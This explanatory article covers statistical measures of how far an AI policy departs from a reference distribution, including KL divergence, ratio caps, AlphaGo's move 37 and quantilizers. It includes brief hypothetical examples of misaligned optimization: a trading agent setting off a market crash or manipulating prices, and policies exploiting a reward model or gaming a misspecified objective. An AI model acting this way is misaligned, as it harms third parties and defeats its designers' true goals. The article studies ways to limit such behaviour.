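# Measuring how extreme an AI policy is by its statistical distance from a reference distribution

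## Policies, reference distributions and the measures of departure

In machine learning, a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Researchers who want to know how far training has moved an AI system often compare its policy with a reference policy, which represents ordinary or expected behavior. A policy is extreme in this statistical sense to the extent that it does things the reference policy would do rarely or never. The best known of several measures of this departure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which Kullback and Leibler introduced in 1951. Developers of language models now use it as a penalty during training to keep a model near its starting point. These measures can rank two policies in different orders, and none of them shows how harmful a policy is.

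### Policies and references

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on fine-tuning language models, uses a thermostat as a simple first example of a policy. The situation is the temperature of the room, the actions are heater on and heater off, and one possible policy turns the heater on with probability 1 below 70°F and with probability 0 otherwise. Most policies of interest spread their probability over many actions.

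A language model is a policy too. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat the text so far as the situation and the next token as the action. Each new token is added to the text, and the process repeats until the model produces an end marker or reaches a length limit. One can also treat the whole response as a single action. Lambert notes that this is usual in training on human feedback, because the score applies to the full response.

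Three kinds of reference are common. A base model, trained only to predict text, represents what people write in general. A supervised fine-tuned model has been trained further to imitate chosen examples of good answers. Lambert reports that this is the usual reference, though some developers use a checkpoint from an earlier round of reinforcement learning. An imitation policy predicts what a particular demonstrator would do, and it need not involve language. For example, in *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) used a traffic simulator to measure departure from a policy built on a common model of human driving.

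Whether a behavior counts as extreme depends heavily on the reference distribution, so a claim that it is extreme is incomplete unless it names the reference. Lambert gave two models the same opening words, "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a base model from Meta, named George W. Bush and then rambled about the governor of Florida, internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a fine-tuned model from the research institute Ai2, gave two tidy sentences about Bush and his terms of office. The tidy answer is presumably unusual relative to the base model, and the rambling one relative to Tülu 3.

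### Six measures

Write π(y) for the probability of an output y under the new policy, and ref(y) for its probability under the reference. The simplest measure looks at one output at a time. Its surprisal is

surprisal(y) = −ln ref(y)

and with natural logarithms the unit is the nat. An output that the reference produces once in a thousand tries has a surprisal of 6.9 nats. By this measure an output is extreme if the reference seldom produces it, however often the new policy does.

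KL divergence compares whole policies. It is the average, over the new policy's outputs, of the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities:

KL(π‖ref) = Σ π(y) · ln( π(y) / ref(y) )

where the sum runs over all outputs. A policy scores high if it often produces what the reference seldom produces. A rare excursion adds to the total only in proportion to its frequency. Splitting the logarithm in two gives a useful identity:

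KL(π‖ref) = (average surprisal of π's outputs) − H(π)

Here H(π) = −Σ π(y) · ln π(y) is the policy's entropy, which measures how widely it spreads its choices. So KL can grow because the outputs become more unusual under the reference distribution, or because the policy narrows its range while each output stays ordinary.

The maximum probability ratio ignores averages and takes the worst case:

largest ratio = max over y of π(y) / ref(y)

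A policy is extreme by this standard if it makes even one output a thousand times more likely than it is under the reference distribution, even if the policy produces that output only once in a million runs.

Chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself, where KL averages its logarithm:

χ²(π‖ref) = Σ π(y) · π(y)/ref(y) − 1 = Σ (π(y) − ref(y))² / ref(y)

The measure does not compress large ratios, so a few of them can dominate the sum. A policy therefore counts as extreme if it fairly regularly raises the probability of rare outputs by large factors.

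Total variation distance counts how much probability has moved, and pays no attention to where it went:

TV(π, ref) = ½ · Σ |π(y) − ref(y)|

(Some authors leave out the half.) By this measure a policy is extreme only if a large share of its behavior has changed.

The support of a policy is the set of outputs to which it gives nonzero probability, {y : π(y) > 0}. Comparing supports gives a binary test of extremeness, based on whether the policy can produce any output that the reference cannot.

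### Three policies against one reference

Suppose a question has four possible answers, and the reference distribution gives A probability 0.9, B 0.0999, C 0.0001, and D 0. Policy 1 always answers A. Policy 2 answers C 1% of the time and splits the other 99% between A and B in the same ratio as the reference. Policy 3 answers D 0.1% of the time and otherwise follows the reference.

| Measure | Policy 1 (always A) | Policy 2 (C 1% of the time) | Policy 3 (D once in 1,000) |
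|---|---|---|---|
| Average surprisal (nats) | 0.105 | 0.414 | infinite |
| KL(π‖ref) (nats) | 0.105 | 0.036 | infinite |
| Largest ratio | 1.11 | 100 | infinite |
| Chi-squared | 0.11 | 0.98 | infinite |
| Total variation | 0.1 | 0.0099 | 0.001 |
| Stays in the reference's support | yes | yes | no |

Policy 1 gives A a probability of 1, where the reference gives 0.9, so only A contributes, and the total is ln(1/0.9) = 0.105 nats. For Policy 2, C contributes 0.01 × ln 100 = 0.046 nats. The other answers, which make up 99% of Policy 2's probability, are slightly less likely than under the reference, which subtracts 0.010 and leaves 0.036 nats.

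KL thus puts Policy 1 about three times as far from the reference as Policy 2, while the largest ratio and chi-squared put Policy 2 further away. Someone who saw only Policy 1's outputs would find nothing odd in them, since each is the reference's most likely answer. Their average surprisal under the reference is 0.105 nats, lower than the 0.326 nats of the reference's own outputs. Policy 1's KL reflects its lost variety, because KL is average surprisal minus the policy's entropy, and Policy 1's entropy is zero.

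The disagreement has a tidy mathematical explanation. van Erven and Harremoës (2012), in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, treat most of these measures as members of one family, the Rényi divergences, which an adjustable number called the order tells apart:

D_α(π‖ref) = 1/(α − 1) · ln Σ π(y)^α · ref(y)^(1−α)

The Rényi divergence approaches KL divergence as its order α approaches 1. It equals ln(1 + χ²) at order 2, and at order infinity it is the logarithm of the largest ratio of the new policy's probability to the reference's. At order 0 it depends only on which actions the new policy gives nonzero probability, and it equals minus the logarithm of the reference's total probability for those actions. A higher order puts more weight on the largest ratios, and the divergence never decreases as the order rises.

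Policy 1 is the reference restricted to one answer, and van Erven and Harremoës show that for any such restriction the divergence is the same at every order, here 0.105. Policy 2's divergence rises from 0 at order 0 to 0.036 at order 1, 0.68 at order 2 and 4.6 at order infinity, and it exceeds Policy 1's above an order of about 1.36. The choice between KL and a ratio measure depends on how heavily a rare but greatly boosted output should count, which is not a purely statistical question. Someone who worries about a single irreversible action has reason to prefer the ratio, while KL may be enough for someone who cares about typical conduct.

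Because of this ordering, if no output has become more than 100 times as likely, the KL divergence cannot exceed ln 100, or about 4.6 nats. A small KL divergence does not limit the ratios in the same way, as Policy 2 shows. It does limit total variation through Pinsker's inequality, which is KL ≥ 2 · TV² when the definition of TV includes the factor of one half.

Policy 3 has the smallest total variation of the three but an infinite KL. *Frequentist Guarantees of Distributed (Non)-Bayesian Inference* (2023) states the usual convention that the divergence is infinite whenever the first distribution gives probability to something the second rules out. Policy 3's KL would therefore be infinite even if it answered D only once in a trillion times. Real language models seldom produce an infinite KL because they give nearly every string some tiny probability, so the practical question is whether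 that probability is large enough to matter.

An output with a minute probability under the reference distribution can still add a lot to the KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues searched for token sequences that a reward model, a program that scores responses, would rate highly, and found strings that an ordinary chat model would essentially never write. They then considered a policy that matches the chat model Llama 2-chat 99% of the time and produces the highest-rated of these strings the other 1%. The string's surprisal under the chat model was about 1,340 nats, and the policy's KL divergence was 13.35 nats, compared with 0.036 for Policy 2. Policy 2 also departs from its reference 1% of the time, so the rarity of the output accounts for the whole difference.

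### Why the direction matters

KL divergence is not symmetric, because KL(π‖ref) averages over what the new policy does and KL(ref‖π) averages over what the reference does. Switching to the second form greatly changes the results for the three policies. Policy 1 is now infinitely far from the reference, because the reference sometimes answers B and Policy 1 never does. Policy 2 scores 0.0095 nats. Policy 3 scores only 0.001 nats, because the reference never produces D, so the average excludes it.

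So KL(ref‖π) is sensitive to omissions. A policy that drops one of the reference's bad behaviors could score as infinitely extreme, while adopting a new behavior could barely raise the score. KL(π‖ref) is better suited to measuring whether an AI system does things its reference would not do, and it is also the direction developers usually penalize. Lambert, using the field's standard term, calls it the reverse KL and describes its effect as a large penalty wherever the new model puts substantial probability on outputs to which the reference gives little. He writes that the opposite direction is closer to the aim of copying a teacher or a demonstrator, where leaving something out is the main error.

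The asymmetry appears again when developers change the reference midway. Suppose a second round of training starts from Policy 2 and uses it as the new reference. Neither model's behavior has changed, but Policy 2 now has a divergence of zero by definition, even with its hundredfold boost to answer C, and the original model has a divergence of 0.0095 nats.

### From tokens to whole responses

The example had one choice and four answers. A language model makes hundreds of choices in a row, and the number of possible responses is infinite. A chain rule connects the two scales. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, so the log-ratio of a whole response is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens. Averaging over responses from the new policy gives

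KL(π‖ref) = average over responses y from π of Σ_t KL( π(·|y_<t) ‖ ref(·|y_<t) )

where y_<t is the part of the response before token t, and each term on the right compares two next-token distributions. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025), a paper on KL penalties in language-model training, describes this breakdown into tokens as the common way of estimating the divergence between whole responses. The partial texts come from the new policy, so a difference between the two models counts only in situations that the new policy actually reaches.

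Small departures add up over a response. If a model made 200 independent choices, each like Policy 1's, the response would have a KL divergence of 21 nats, although each token contributes only 0.105 nats. The ratios multiply, so the largest ratio for the response would be about 1.4 billion. With 200 choices like Policy 2's, the KL would be only 7.2 nats, but the largest ratio would reach 10 to the power 400, for a string of 200 Cs that the policy will in practice never write. To interpret a KL or a ratio, readers need to know whether it refers to a token or a response, and how long the responses are.

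Developers can't compute the sum over all possible responses, so they estimate it. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) examines the standard method, which draws responses from the new policy and averages their log-ratios. The method is right on average but noisy, and it can give a negative estimate even though KL divergence is never negative. Under Policy 2, for example, 99 answers in 100 have a log-ratio of −0.01, and the other, C, has a log-ratio of 4.6 and accounts for the whole divergence. A sample of 50 answers contains no C about 60% of the time, and the estimate then comes out slightly below zero.

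Their remedy is to sample the partial texts but compute the divergence between the next-token distributions exactly at each step. They prove that this never increases the variance. They also tested it on GPT-2, an early language model, which they had fine-tuned to write positive film reviews, and it gave the most stable estimates of the methods they compared. For a question with a one-token answer, like the one above, the method would return 0.036 without sampling error.

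### Unusual, heavily optimized, harmful

Everyday talk of "extreme" behavior runs together three properties, and the measures above capture only the property of being unusual relative to a reference.

An outcome's low probability does not by itself show that anything aimed at it, so measuring optimization also requires a goal. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky (2008) proposed ranking all outcomes from worst to best, finding the fraction that are at least as good as the one achieved, and taking the negative base-2 logarithm of that fraction. If a quarter of all outcomes are at least as good, the result represents two bits of optimization. He also considered a coin that lands in a random-looking sequence over 30 flips. Every 30-flip sequence has the same probability, about one in a billion, and so the same surprisal. But if the goal is to get as many heads as possible, 30 heads represent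 30 bits of optimization, while a sequence with 15 heads represents only about 0.8, because more than half of all sequences do at least as well.

A heavily optimized policy does not look unusual if the reference was already close to the optimum. If A is the correct answer in the example, Policy 1 does the task as well as any policy could, and its outputs are the least surprising ones available. Yudkowsky makes the related point that human judges give little credit for a solution that seems obvious to them, even if a chimpanzee would find it very hard to reach.

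Writers on AI risk often use "extreme" to mean heavily optimized. The Alignment Forum article *edge instantiation* warns that a system whose goal is either met or not met, with no higher score to gain, might still adopt an "extreme strategy" to make success as likely as possible. The strategy is extreme in the sense that the system is optimizing hard, and a given reference distribution might or might not have produced it.

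A policy can be extreme without being harmful. The forum post *How to measure optimisation power* points out that a count of bits measures how hard a solution is to find, not how good it is. On this view, there is nothing to fear from an AI whose solution is ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one but only slightly better. Assessing harm requires a judgment about outcomes that the probabilities don't provide. Laidlaw and colleagues base it on the true reward, meaning the designer's actual objective. They count optimization as having gone wrong when a policy trained on an imperfect score ends up with less true reward than the reference policy, regardless of how far the policy has moved.

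Suppose the question in the example is medical. Answer C might be the correct diagnosis of a rare disease, which the reference almost always misses, or it might be a lethal dose. Policy 2 has the same KL divergence (0.036 nats), largest ratio (100) and chi-squared (0.98) in both cases.

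## AlphaGo's move 37: the likelihood of one action under an imitation policy

In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. Its 37th move in game two is probably the best-known case of a machine doing something people would almost never do. DeepMind put the chance of a human playing that move at about one in ten thousand. This is the move's likelihood under an imitation policy, and it corresponds to a surprisal of 9.2 nats.

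### How AlphaGo came to predict human moves

In *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues describe the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015. They took 29.4 million positions from 160,000 games by players ranked 6 to 9 dan on KGS, an online Go server. For each position, a 13-layer neural network gave a probability for every legal move. Training adjusted the network to raise the log-probability of the move the human had played, which is the same as lowering the average surprisal of human moves. On positions held back for testing, the network's top choice matched the human's 57% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier result from another group.

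The team then trained a copy of the network to win games against earlier versions of itself, and it beat the imitation network in more than 80% of games. They still used the imitation network to guide AlphaGo's search because it worked better there. They guessed that this was because humans pick a diverse set of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one.

The search plays out many possible continuations. At each step it tries the move with the highest total of

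value(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + n(a))

Here value(a) is the average estimated result of the continuations tried so far, P(a) is the imitation network's probability for the move, n(a) is the number of times the search has tried it, N is the number of tries for all moves in that position, and c is a constant. A move with a probability of 0.0001 gets a thousandth of the bonus of an equally tried move with a probability of 0.1, so the search at first mostly tries moves that look human. But the bonus for a move shrinks as the search keeps trying it, and the choice comes to depend mostly on value(a). AlphaGo plays the move that the search has tried most often. It can therefore choose a move that people would seldom consider if the move's estimated value stays high as the search continues, which is presumably what happened with move 37.

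### Where the figure comes from

DeepMind gave the figure in a post on the Google blog just after the match, explaining only that it was "based on our data". The post gives the same one-in-ten-thousand chance for Lee's move 78 in game four, the only game he won. Google DeepMind's current page about the program, *AlphaGo*, repeats both figures.

In a documentary film about the match, a member of the team explains that he looked up AlphaGo's own probability for move 37 after commentators had said that no human would choose it. For Lee's move 78, the team reads out 0.007%, or about 1 in 14,000, according to a machine transcript of the film on Coconote. The transcript is full of errors, so the exact number is uncertain. It is consistent with a remark by DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis, who told BBC radio that AlphaGo had given Lee's move a "vanishingly small probability", according to the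 British Go Association's report on the games, *Google DeepMind Challenge Match*.

Both figures are estimates from a neural network. Nobody could have counted how often people play these moves, because the exact positions had almost certainly never come up before. The network's 57% accuracy is a measure of its top choices, so it is only weak evidence that humans play its one-in-ten-thousand moves that rarely. Errors in an imitation policy's probabilities matter more when a system has an incentive to exploit them, as the later tutoring agent example shows.

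### What one in ten thousand shows

If AlphaGo's search would have chosen move 37 every time, its policy gave the move a probability of 1. In that position, the policy's KL divergence from the imitation network was then 9.2 nats, and the largest probability ratio was 10,000. By any of these measures, AlphaGo did something extreme relative to human play, but none of them measures how good the move was.

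In *From games to biology and beyond*, Hassabis (2026) recalls that professional commentators at first took the move for a mistake. About a hundred moves later, the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it. Their reaction was reasonable because most moves that unlikely are bad. Silver and colleagues estimate that a Go position has about 250 legal moves. Suppose an imitation network splits 99% of its probability evenly among 20 of them and the remaining 1% evenly among the other 230. Each of the 230 then has a probability of about 1 in 23,000. A very weak player who chose moves at random would play one of these 230 moves 92% of the time, and each would look more extreme than move 37 did. This player's average surprisal would be 9.5 nats per move.

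The same numbers also make a single unlikely move look less remarkable. If the network predicts humans correctly, they choose one of those 230 moves 1% of the time, or once or twice in a game of 150 moves. Most games would therefore contain a move of this kind, even though each particular one has only a 1-in-23,000 chance of being chosen. This split of the probability is invented, and a real network may leave less for its least likely moves. Still, to judge how unusual move 37 was, a reader needs to know how often strong players make any move with a probability that low, which the published figure doesn't show.

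In game four, Lee's move 78 turned the game in his favor, and the British Go Association reports that AlphaGo played some strange moves towards the end, before losing. The imitation network may well have given tiny probabilities to both Lee's winning move and AlphaGo's strange ones. Telling them apart requires an estimate of how good each move is, which AlphaGo's search stores separately from the move's probability.

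### From moves to text

Likelihood is harder to use for text because a response contains many choices. Suppose the tokens in an ordinary 500-token answer have an average surprisal of 2 nats. The answer's total surprisal is 1,000 nats, so its likelihood is e^−1000, or about 1 in 10^434. Nearly every answer of that length is about as improbable, so a rule that flagged anything below one in ten thousand would flag all of them. Lowering the threshold wouldn't help, because fifty tokens of gibberish at 10 nats each have a likelihood of e^−500, which is far higher than the ordinary answer's.

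The usual repair is to divide by the number of tokens, T:

per-token surprisal = −(1/T) · Σ_t ln ref(y_t | y_<t)

perplexity = exp(per-token surprisal)

The ordinary answer has a per-token surprisal of 2 nats and a perplexity of e², or 7.4. On average, its tokens are as hard to predict as a choice among 7.4 equally likely options. The gibberish has a perplexity of about 22,000, so perplexity correctly ranks it as more surprising than the ordinary answer. Researchers also use perplexity to check whether a reasoning model's answers were already likely under its base model, as a later section explains.

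However, averaging can hide a single unlikely token. If one token in the 500-token answer has the surprisal of move 37, the average rises only from 2 to about 2.014 nats and the perplexity from 7.4 to 7.5, though that token can reverse the meaning of the answer or change a dose. Finding one unusual action inside a long response requires examining the tokens separately, but as in Go, many harmless choices are individually unlikely.

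### Sequences that are too likely

So far, "extreme" has meant having a low likelihood, but a long sequence can also be abnormal because its likelihood is very high. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely sequence of 100 flips is 100 heads, with a probability of 0.6^100, or about 6.5 × 10^−23. Any particular sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails is about 11 million times less likely, but there are about 1.4 × 10^28 such sequences, with a combined probability of 8%. Only one sequence has 100 heads, so someone who had completed a run of 100 flips every second since the beginning of the universe would almost certainly never have seen it.

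The coin's entropy is 0.673 nats per flip, and in a long run the average surprisal per flip nearly always comes out close to that. The sequence of 100 heads has only 0.511 nats per flip, so it's too predictable to be a normal product of this coin. The *typical set* makes this precise. For a tolerance ε, it contains the sequences of length n that satisfy

| −(1/n) · ln ref(y) − H | ≤ ε

where H is the entropy per flip. With ε = 0.05 and n = 100, the typical set consists of all sequences with 48 to 72 heads. The coin produces one of these about 99% of the time, and the most likely sequence of all isn't among them. For longer runs the probability of landing in the set approaches 1.

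The coin has a fixed entropy per flip, but the average surprisal of a text need not settle at a fixed value as the text gets longer. *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation* (2022) points out that the strict definition of typicality requires such a value, called an entropy rate, and that language models aren't guaranteed to have one. Tan, Valvoda and colleagues (2024), in *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models*, avoid this problem by defining typicality for a collection of N independently sampled texts, which is typical if its average surprisal *per text* is within ε of the model's entropy. The chance of drawing an atypical collection is at most V/(Nε²), where V is the variance of the surprisal of a single text, so it shrinks as the collection grows.

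### Repetitive text

Language models showed the same effect in practice. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) had GPT-2 Large continue the openings of web documents, generating 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens with each of several methods. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely next token. Beam search keeps several of the most likely partial texts at each step. Pure sampling draws each token at random from the model's probabilities. Nucleus sampling, which the paper introduced, draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability reaches a chosen threshold, here 95%. The researchers counted a passage as repetitive if it ended with the same phrase at least three times.

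| Text | Perplexity | Nats per token | Repetitive passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 12.38 | 2.52 | 0.28% |
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 0.41 | 73.66% |
| Beam search | 1.48 | 0.39 | 28.94% |
| Pure sampling | 22.73 | 3.12 | 0.22% |
| Nucleus sampling | 13.13 | 2.57 | 0.36% |

Given an opening about unicorns in the Andes, beam search repeatedly wrote the name of a Mexican university. This text was far more likely under the model than human writing is, yet no reader would take it for normal. The researchers found that each repetition of a phrase made the next one more probable. Pure sampling erred in the other direction and produced incoherent text. They attributed this to the tens of thousands of tokens that each have a low probability but together are chosen too often, much like the 230 unlikely moves in the Go example.

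KL divergence ranks these methods differently from perplexity. With GPT-2 as the reference, pure sampling has a divergence of zero, but its text was incoherent. Greedy decoding always gives the same continuation for a given opening, so its entropy is zero and its KL equals its surprisal, about 81 nats for 200 tokens. Nucleus sampling restricts the model to part of its range, as Policy 1 did, so its divergence is at most −ln 0.95, or 0.051 nats, per token. Staying close to GPT-2 did not guarantee good text because GPT-2 was itself an imperfect imitation of human writing.

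Matching the perplexity of human text wasn't enough either. Holtzman and colleagues could reach the human level by adjusting the randomness of pure sampling or by tuning top-k sampling, which draws from a fixed number of the most likely tokens, but both methods then had problems with coherence.

They conjectured that people avoid stating the obvious, so good writing keeps moving to less predictable and more informative words. *Locally typical sampling*, a method from 2022, builds on a similar idea. *Advancing Decoding Strategies* (2025), which proposes refinements to it, gives the condition for a token as

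| −ln p(token) − H(p) | ≤ ε

where p is the distribution for the next token and H(p) its entropy. The rule can exclude the most likely token. If one token has a probability of 0.3 and 70 others have 0.01 each, the entropy is 3.58 nats. The favorite's surprisal is 2.38 nats below that, while the others are only 1.02 nats above it, so a tolerance of 1.5 rules out the favorite. The method's developers tested it on summaries and stories, where it was about as good as nucleus and top-k sampling and produced fewer repetitive loops.

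Later work suggests that repetition comes at least partly from the training data, and not only from choosing likely tokens. Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, found a strong correlation between repetition in the training data and repetition in the output. When they selectively dropped the model's attention to repeated words during training, loops became much less common. *DharmaOCR* (2026), a paper on small language models that read text from images, still treats repetitive loops as a failure to guard against and says they have no single root cause.

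The relation between likelihood and quality also changes when developers train a model on human preferences. Tan and colleagues summarize earlier findings that the quality of text rises with its probability up to a point near the entropy of human writing, then falls. They then consider a model trained to earn a high reward, a score meant to reflect those preferences, while staying close to its original version. In the ideal case, the log-probability of a text under the trained model equals its log-probability under the original model, plus its reward divided by a constant, plus another constant. In a large sample, the average log-probability under the trained model is almost certainly close to a fixed value. A sample with a higher average reward must therefore have a lower average log-probability under the original model. Tan and colleagues also found this trade-off between averages in openly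 available models. Individual texts need not follow it, and they observed a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend across groups disappears or reverses within them. The reward is also only a model's estimate of what people prefer.

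## Quantilizers: a cap on how far any action's probability may rise

AlphaGo used predictions of human moves to guide its search, but it could still choose a move that people would almost never play. A quantilizer is an AI system design that limits such choices. It favors actions with a high estimated value, but it caps the largest probability ratio, so no action can be more than a chosen number of times as likely as it is under the reference distribution.

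Jessica Taylor proposed the design in a paper for a 2016 workshop, while she was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. She was concerned about a system maximizing a utility function (a numerical score for outcomes) that omits something its operators care about. MIRI's 2015 announcement of her work, *New paper*, gives the example of a system that tries to make money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash.

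### How a quantilizer chooses

A quantilizer needs a reference distribution, an estimate of each action's utility, and a fraction q between 0 and 1. It ranks the actions by estimated utility and keeps the top-ranked ones whose combined reference probability is q. It then picks one of these at random, in proportion to their reference probabilities. With q = 1, it simply samples from the reference distribution. As q approaches 0, it comes to choose the highest-ranked action that the reference could produce.

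Suppose the reference describes how human traders behave, and q is 0.1. The numbers here are invented.

| Action | Estimated profit | Reference | Quantilizer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set off a crash and bet on it | 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 10 |
| Trade on short-term news | 12 | 0.049 | 0.49 | 10 |
| Buy a few well-researched shares | 8 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Hold an index fund | 5 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |

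The top two actions have a combined reference probability of 0.05. Buying shares straddles the 0.1 cutoff, so only 0.05 of its 0.25 counts. Dividing each action's counted probability by 0.1 gives the quantilizer's probabilities. The quantilizer sets off the crash once in 100 decisions on average, ten times as often as the human traders. A maximizer would set it off every time.

In general, an action above the cutoff has the probability ref(a)/q, an action at the cutoff has that much or less, and an action below it has none. So for every action

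Q(a) ≤ ref(a) / q

If the cutoff falls between two actions, every action the quantilizer takes has a ratio of 1/q, and the KL divergence from the reference is ln(1/q). If an action straddles the cutoff, the divergence is lower. For the trader, it is 1.5 nats, compared with ln 10, or about 2.3 nats. Policy 1 in the earlier four-answer example is a 0.9-quantilizer if A has the highest estimated utility.

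### What the cap guarantees

Let c(a) be the harm an action does that the estimated utility leaves out. Nobody needs to know what this harm is, only that it is never negative. Multiplying both sides of the cap by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

Σ Q(a) · c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ ref(a) · c(a)

The quantilizer's expected cost is thus at most 1/q times the reference's. The factor is 10 for a 0.1-quantilizer and 100 for a 0.01-quantilizer. If the crash does $1 million of harm and the trader's other actions do none, the expected harm is $1,000 for the human traders, $10,000 for the 0.1-quantilizer and $1 million for the maximizer.

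Taylor also proved that no policy under the same restriction has higher expected utility than the q-quantilizer, by the quantilizer's own estimate. The restriction is that expected cost must be at most 1/q times the reference's for every non-negative cost function. If a policy made one action more than 1/q times as likely as the reference does, it would break the restriction for a cost function that is positive only for that action. Every permitted policy must therefore respect the cap on every action. The best permitted policy gives the highest-ranked actions, in order, as much probability as the cap allows until none is left, which is what a quantilizer does. So someone who has no idea where the harm lies has reason to measure extremity by the largest ratio of an action's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference.

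MIRI argues that the cap also helps answer an old objection to satisficing, the strategy of accepting any action that is good enough. A satisficer might reach its threshold by building a maximizer and handing it the decision. A quantilizer will seldom do this if doing so is very unlikely under the reference distribution.

The theorem assumes that hidden costs are never negative. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examines what happens without this assumption. It splits the true reward into the proxy reward, which the agent is given, and a hidden remainder. If the remainder is never positive and averages −k under the reference distribution, a quantilizer's average true reward is at least its average proxy reward minus k/q. If the remainder can be positive up to some limit, a quantilizer still gives the best worst-case guarantee. If the remainder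 has a lower limit but no upper limit, either pure imitation or pure optimization gives a better guarantee. If it has neither limit, only exact imitation has any guarantee.

Carey also shows that a policy has no guarantee if it ever takes an action the reference never takes, because that action can do any amount of harm without affecting the reference's average. When actions vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel, this rules out any system that always picks one exact action, including one that picks the action with the best weighted sum of reward and similarity to human behavior.

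Even within the support, a disaster may be too rare to show up in data. In a comment on Adam Jermyn's forum post *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a reader points out that the guarantee disappears if an action's hidden cost has no upper limit, and Jermyn replies that he doubts there are useful limits. The inequality actually needs only a finite average cost under the reference. But an action with a reference probability of one in a billion can account for most of that average cost without anyone having seen it happen, so the bound may hold without giving developers a number they can use.

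### How far a KL budget lets a rare action rise

A 0.01-quantilizer has a KL divergence of at most ln 100, or 4.605 nats. But as Policy 2 showed, a KL budget of that size still lets an action's probability rise by more than a factor of 100, and by far more if the action is rare.

Take an action with reference probability p, and suppose a policy raises it to x. The cheapest way to do this is to keep all the other actions in their original proportions, so they can be treated as a single outcome. The divergence is then

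KL = x · ln(x/p) + (1 − x) · ln((1 − x)/(1 − p))

Let p be one in a million. The quantilizer can raise the action to at most 0.000001/0.01, which is 0.0001, or one in 10,000. Now try x = 0.38 in the formula:

0.38 · ln(0.38/0.000001) = 0.38 · 12.848 = 4.882

0.62 · ln(0.62/0.999999) = 0.62 · (−0.478) = −0.296

The total is 4.586 nats, just under the budget of 4.605 nats, which the policy reaches at x = 0.381. A policy limited only by this budget can therefore take the one-in-a-million action about 38% of the time. That is about 380,000 times the action's reference probability and about 3,800 times the quantilizer's limit.

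| Reference probability | Most a 0.01-quantilizer allows | Most a budget of 4.605 nats allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 75% |
| 1 in a million | 0.01% | 38% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.00001% | 25% |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.00000001% | 18% |

The two limits agree for an action that the reference takes once in 100 times and diverge sharply below that. The quantilizer's limit falls in proportion to p. Under the KL budget, the price of raising an action to x is roughly x · ln(1/p), and the logarithm grows slowly. An action a million times rarer than another costs only 13.8 · x nats more. (A chi-squared limit of 99, the quantilizer's own value, falls in between and would let the one-in-a-million action reach about 1%.)

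Shrinking the budget is a poor way to get the same protection. The budget would have to be about 0.00036 nats to guarantee that the one-in-a-million action's probability stays at or below one in 10,000. A quantilizer with a divergence that small would discard only the worst 0.036% of the reference's behavior, leaving little room to improve on the reference.

A policy reaches the 38% maximum only if it uses its whole KL budget to raise the probability of one action. Whether training pushes it to do this depends on how highly the proxy reward rates that action. In the trader example, a crash scores 1,000 and the next best action scores 12, so a trader with a KL budget would have a strong incentive to use it to make a crash more likely.

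### An unsafe reference

These guarantees limit risk only relative to the reference. If the people behind the reference cause a disaster once in 10,000 decisions, a 0.01-quantilizer may cause one as often as once in 100. Suppose developers want q = 0.01 and will accept a one-in-a-million chance of disaster per decision. The reference's chance of disaster must then be no more than one in 100 million. To be 95% confident of that from observation alone, they would need about 300 million reference decisions without a disaster.

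Nobody knows how to write down a distribution that trustworthy. Jermyn suggests training a language model on human text and prompting it to describe how a good person would carry out the task. But the model might continue the text as someone who merely believes they are good, which would fit the prompt equally well.

A reference can also be unsuitable even when its actions aren't reckless. MIRI notes that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions often have very high or very low utility. Suppose everyday choices have large, unforeseeable side effects, and the good effects cancel out the bad on average. The average harm under the reference is then large, even though people do fine overall. A quantilizer may multiply that harm by up to 1/q, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will preserve the offsetting benefits.

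A commenter on Jermyn's post replies that quantilizers are for cases where the reference is safe and the task doesn't require filtering very hard. The commenter seems right about this, but concedes most of the objection. The commenter also expects flaws in the reference to matter more than the statistical drawback of filtering.

### Repeated choices

The cap applies to each decision separately, but the ratios multiply over a series of decisions, as they did over Policy 1's 200 choices, so harms can build up. Suppose a trading system makes 20 orders in a row, and at each step the reference buys or sells with equal probability. A 0.5-quantilizer always takes the option it ranks higher, which only doubles that option's probability. But if one particular sequence of 20 orders would manipulate the market, and the quantilizer ranks the next order in that sequence higher at every step, it produces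 the sequence every time. The reference would produce it about once in a million runs.

This matters mainly for harms that depend on the combination of orders, which inspecting orders one at a time would not reveal. If each of 20 independent orders instead does its own damage, the expected total is still at most 1/q times the reference's.

The natural remedy is to treat a whole plan as one action and quantilize once, so that the cap applies to the full sequence. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* gives an algorithm for doing this in finite Markov decision processes, a standard model in which each action affects the next situation. The algorithm's running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, so quantilizing in this setting is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimization. However, these models are far smaller than the range of things a language model could write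 over a week of work.

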